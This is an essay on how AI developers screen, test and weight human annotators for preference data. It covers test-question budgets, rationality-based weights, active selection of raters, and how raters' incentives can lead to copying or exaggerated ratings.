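The table applies this to an annotator who scores 90%. The last column uses the log-odds rule, with an average annotator's weight set to 1.

| Test questions | Distance to move (k) | Estimated accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 82.4% | 1.11 |
| 50 | 44% | 84.4% | 1.22 |
| 200 | 76% | 87.6% | 1.41 |
| 500 | 89% | 88.9% | 1.50 |

Using the 90% without adjustment would give a weight of 1.58. If true accuracies varied by 10 points instead of 5, 50 questions would be enough to justify moving the estimate 76% of the way toward 90%. With a 5-point variation, that takes 200 questions.

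With so little variation, accurate weights may not change any verdicts, as with the earlier panel of three similar raters. They are more useful for breaking ties. For four annotators with accuracies of 75%, 80%, 80% and 85%, a majority vote with ties settled by a coin toss is right 89.7% of the time, and perfect weights raise that to 91.4%. The weights could also affect a reward model trained on the individual votes, because they change the size of the score gap even when the same answer wins.

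Annotators would need to do a lot of ordinary work to justify this much testing. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of test questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. By that rule, a worker would need to provide 2,500 labels to justify 50 test questions, and 40,000 to justify 200. The rule comes from tasks such as estimating prices, though, so it may not fit comparisons of chatbot answers.

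Ambiguous questions make testing much more expensive. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges carefully a fraction η of the time and guesses otherwise. If an expert judges the same pair, the chance that they agree is

½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½)

where p is the chance that a careful annotator prefers the first answer and q is the chance that the expert does. If both are 95%, a careful annotator agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time and a random clicker 50%. If both are 60%, the careful annotator agrees only 52% of the time, so it would take hundreds of times as many questions to tell the two apart.

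On three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues studied, a company would have to inspect 100 to 500 judgments per annotator to reliably detect when an annotator wasn't taking enough care. They point out that an annotator might make 1,000 judgments a week. A company that could afford experts to check several hundred of them every week could hire the experts to annotate instead.

Asking some questions twice, as suggested earlier, is cheaper because it needs no expert, but it measures only consistency.

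### What developers and data providers do

Published accounts mostly describe selecting raters and then counting their votes equally. In the examples in the first section, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia differed in how strictly they screened or filtered raters, but none of them weighted raters individually. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent AI projects reduce annotators' votes to a majority label, which discards the size of the majority.

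After hiring, companies mainly rely on inspection. Liu and colleagues, who include a researcher at Meta, describe the usual quality control as expert checking, in which a manager, inspector or senior annotator reviews a sample of an annotator's work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a related paper from largely the same team, describes annotation as depending on an honour code or cumbersome expert checks. The engineers who receive the labels usually treat them as correct. These descriptions come from researchers, not company policies, so individual developers may do more.

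CrowdFlower, a data-labeling platform, sorted its workers into three levels by their accuracy on earlier jobs. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) used workers from the second level, who had completed over a hundred test questions across many kinds of jobs. These workers still had to score at least 70% on a quiz before starting.

*SemStyle* (2018), a study of automatic image captions, used the same 70% threshold on CrowdFlower and then gave every remaining worker an equal vote. Its researchers removed or revised test questions that workers kept getting wrong, and added new ones on which all three annotators had agreed, as the platform's documentation suggested. An expert who noticed something everyone else missed would lose marks, as with Crowd-BT's approximate answer key.

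### Four ways to use a limited budget

A developer could keep this routine of screening followed by equal votes, or try to learn more about each rater:

| Method | Main cost | How it can fail | Check against equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove spammers, then weight equally | A short test for everyone | Leaves real differences in expertise unused | Combine votes with and without the removed raters on new test questions |
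| Performance weights by subject | Many test questions in every subject | Luck looks like specialist skill | Set weights on half of each subject's questions and compare verdicts on the rest |
| Inferred weights anchored by test questions | Overlapping comparisons, plus some known answers | The majority's shared bias outweighs the known answers | Leave some known answers out of the fit and see which method predicts them |
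| Choose whom to ask | Estimates of reliability and price for each rater | A few people end up making most of the judgments | Spend the same budget on random assignment and compare the results |

Removing spammers takes far less data than weighting raters, because random clickers differ so much from everyone else. With a 70% pass mark on 20 two-option questions, about 6% of random clickers pass and about 9% of people with a true accuracy of 80% fail. With 50 questions, the figures fall to 0.3% and 3%. In an early study on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* (2011), a small number of people produced the vast majority of the random-looking answers. Making a fifth of the comparisons test items and limiting how much anyone could do in a day greatly reduced the problem.

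Subject weights require many questions per annotator, since fifty in each of ten subjects is 500. A developer can use fewer by shrinking each subject score towards that person's own overall accuracy instead of the group average. This makes sense because the forecasting tournaments suggest that skill carries over fairly well between similar tasks. Suppose an annotator is right 85% of the time overall, and people's accuracy typically varies by 5 points between subjects. If this annotator gets 95% of 50 medical questions right, the best estimate of their medical accuracy is about 90%.

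Inferred weights can require fewer test questions, because the developer can check the weights as a whole without measuring each person precisely. Suppose 50 annotators each answer 20 test questions, and the developer compares the accuracy of the half with higher β to that of the half with lower β. Each half gave 500 answers, so the difference has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the higher-β half scores at least 5 points better, β is probably measuring something useful. If it scores no better, β may only be measuring conformity, and the developer has a good reason to keep equal weights.

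All of these checks need quite a lot of data, because two weighting methods usually give the same verdict. Suppose learned weights change 4% of verdicts and are right in 60% of those cases. On 1,000 held-out questions, they would change 40 verdicts, 24 for the better and 16 for the worse, which could easily be luck. About 2,500 questions would produce 100 changed verdicts, enough for a 60–40 split to be fairly convincing. Experts would need to judge only the 100 questions on which the methods disagree, ideally without knowing which method chose which answer.

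### Choosing whom to ask

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) uses an algorithm to choose whom to ask and when, whereas the other methods weight judgments the developer has already paid for. At each step, the algorithm can either act on the information it has or pay a particular person to compare two items. It plans several steps ahead, weighing the cost of a question against the value of better decisions later.

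In their main example, a system recommends conferences to a student. Application papers have a relevance of 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1, but the system doesn't know these values. At one conference, 80% of papers are about applications and 20% are about theory, for an average relevance of 6.6. At another, 20% are about applications and 80% are about benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If application papers had a relevance of only 6, the second conference would have the higher average, 5.2 compared with 5.0. The system therefore has to learn how much more relevant application papers are, as well as which kind of paper is most relevant.

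It can ask three professors, whose β values are 0, 0.01 and 50. Freedman and colleagues note that the noisy second professor is sometimes more informative than the nearly perfect third, since mistakes can reveal the size of a gap. But a β of 0.01 is too low to be much use. That professor would prefer applications to benchmarks 50.7% of the time if the gap were 3 and 50.2% if it were 1, and telling the two gaps apart reliably would take tens of thousands of answers. Someone with a β of 1 would prefer applications 95% of the time with the larger gap and 73% with the smaller.

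Freedman and colleagues tested the method on 20 versions of this problem. It earned more than strategies that gathered information for a fixed period and then stopped, and it learned the relevance of each kind of paper more accurately. But the fixed strategies were easy to beat because they only asked the second professor, whose answers are almost random. The method also did better than a version of itself that couldn't choose which professor to ask. A simple rule of always asking the best professor would have avoided the two useless ones without any planning. Daniels-Koch and Freedman had already found that a similar rule worked well for simulated teachers with different areas of expertise.

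When two answers are close in quality, the information in one choice is proportional to the square of the rater's rationality, β. An expert with β = 2 is therefore worth paying up to four times as much as an annotator with β = 1. When one answer is much better, the annotator's choices can be more informative, because the expert almost never makes the mistakes that would show how large the gap is.

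Choosing raters this way makes sense only for questions with a shared standard. Freedman and colleagues assume that everyone has the same underlying preferences, and they leave conflicts of values to social choice theory. If the developer applied the method to contested questions, it could stop consulting people with unusual views altogether. Even on factual questions, the developer should keep assigning some work at random. Otherwise it will never discover that a rater it seldom uses has improved or that one it often uses has become careless.

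### When the test is easier than the job

Good test questions have clear answers, which tends to make them easy. In the paper on golden questions, Liu and colleagues recommend choosing the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain, then having experts review them. On most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model matched the human label on more than 90% of the pairs when only the most certain tenth was counted. It matched much less often across all pairs.

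They also tested such questions on 90 annotators recruited through Prolific, giving some annotators these questions and others obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". Passing the realistic questions predicted accuracy on the remaining pairs better than passing the obvious checks did. This supports using realistic test questions to detect inattention, but it doesn't show that they can be used to distinguish a good expert from a merely careful annotator.

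In the Boltzmann model, easy questions should work well for estimating β, and the most informative ones are those the rater gets right about 92% of the time. But this assumes that mistakes on easy and hard questions have the same cause. In practice, people miss an obvious answer mostly because they weren't paying attention, and miss a subtle bug because they don't understand the code. An attentive rater with no programming experience could get a perfect score on easy questions and still be unable to compare two difficult programs.

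The problem is worst when the AI's output is too hard for most people to judge. Suppose only 30% of annotators can tell that a convincing answer is wrong. A majority vote of 15 annotators would then be right just 5% of the time. Weights could help if the developer knew who the 30% were, but easy test questions wouldn't identify them, and inferred weights would favour the majority.

Developers could make harder tests from tasks where an answer is easier to check than to judge. Annotators could assess a long proof before proof-checking software does, or predict whether a program will fail tests they haven't seen. They could also judge answers about events that haven't happened yet, as forecasters do. These tests would be difficult in the right way, but they would work only in subjects where an outside check exists. Someone good at finding errors in proofs may be no better than average at noticing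 bad medical advice.

### Raters who know how the scoring works

People whose pay or influence depends on a score may change their behaviour, for example by doing just enough to pass. In a model from the golden-questions paper, annotators receive a bonus if their estimated quality is above a threshold. More test questions make the estimate more precise, so annotators can reduce their effort until they are only just above the threshold. More testing therefore doesn't raise quality unless the company also raises the threshold.

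In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues find that pay that rises steadily with measured quality works better than an all-or-nothing bonus. Under either scheme, the company does worse than it would if it could observe quality perfectly. Once the number of test questions is large, quadrupling it cuts this shortfall to about a quarter of its previous size with steadily rising pay, but only to a little under half with a bonus.

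Workers can also learn to recognise the test questions. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that if a large batch contains only a few test questions, workers can work together to identify them and save their effort for those. For example, a test question that hundreds of workers have seen is easy to spot if ordinary questions go to three or four people each. A developer therefore needs a large and changing supply of test questions, which adds to the cost of performance weights.

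When the score depends on agreement, raters have a reason to report what they expect others to say. In *Crowdsourcing Question-Answer Meaning Representations* (2017), workers who checked other people's questions had to maintain more than 70% agreement with other workers. Such a rule catches careless people but also penalises anyone who is right when most others are wrong. Weights based on inferred rationality create the same incentive if raters know that a high β brings more work or influence.

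Copying can increase agreement among annotators while making their combined answer less accurate. Suppose five annotators are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. Their majority vote is right 94% of the time. If all five instead report the same guess about the popular answer, and that guess is right 80% of the time, the majority vote is right only 80% of the time. A method that infers weights would count their perfect agreement as accuracy, as in the earlier example of one rater copying another.

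Some raters may care more about the outcome than the pay. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating would make the average 5, but a rating of 0 would lower it to 4, which is closer to what this rater wants. The median would be 6 either way, so exaggerating would achieve nothing. A developer who counts "much better" three times as heavily as "slightly better" gives raters the same reason to exaggerate.

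*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines what it would take to remove this incentive completely. No rater should be able to expect a final model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters do. This is hard because social choice theorists have proved that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards dishonest votes.

A developer can guard against copying, at least, in the same way as against a shared bias, by including test questions whose correct answer is unpopular. An annotator who reports the expected consensus will get these questions wrong.
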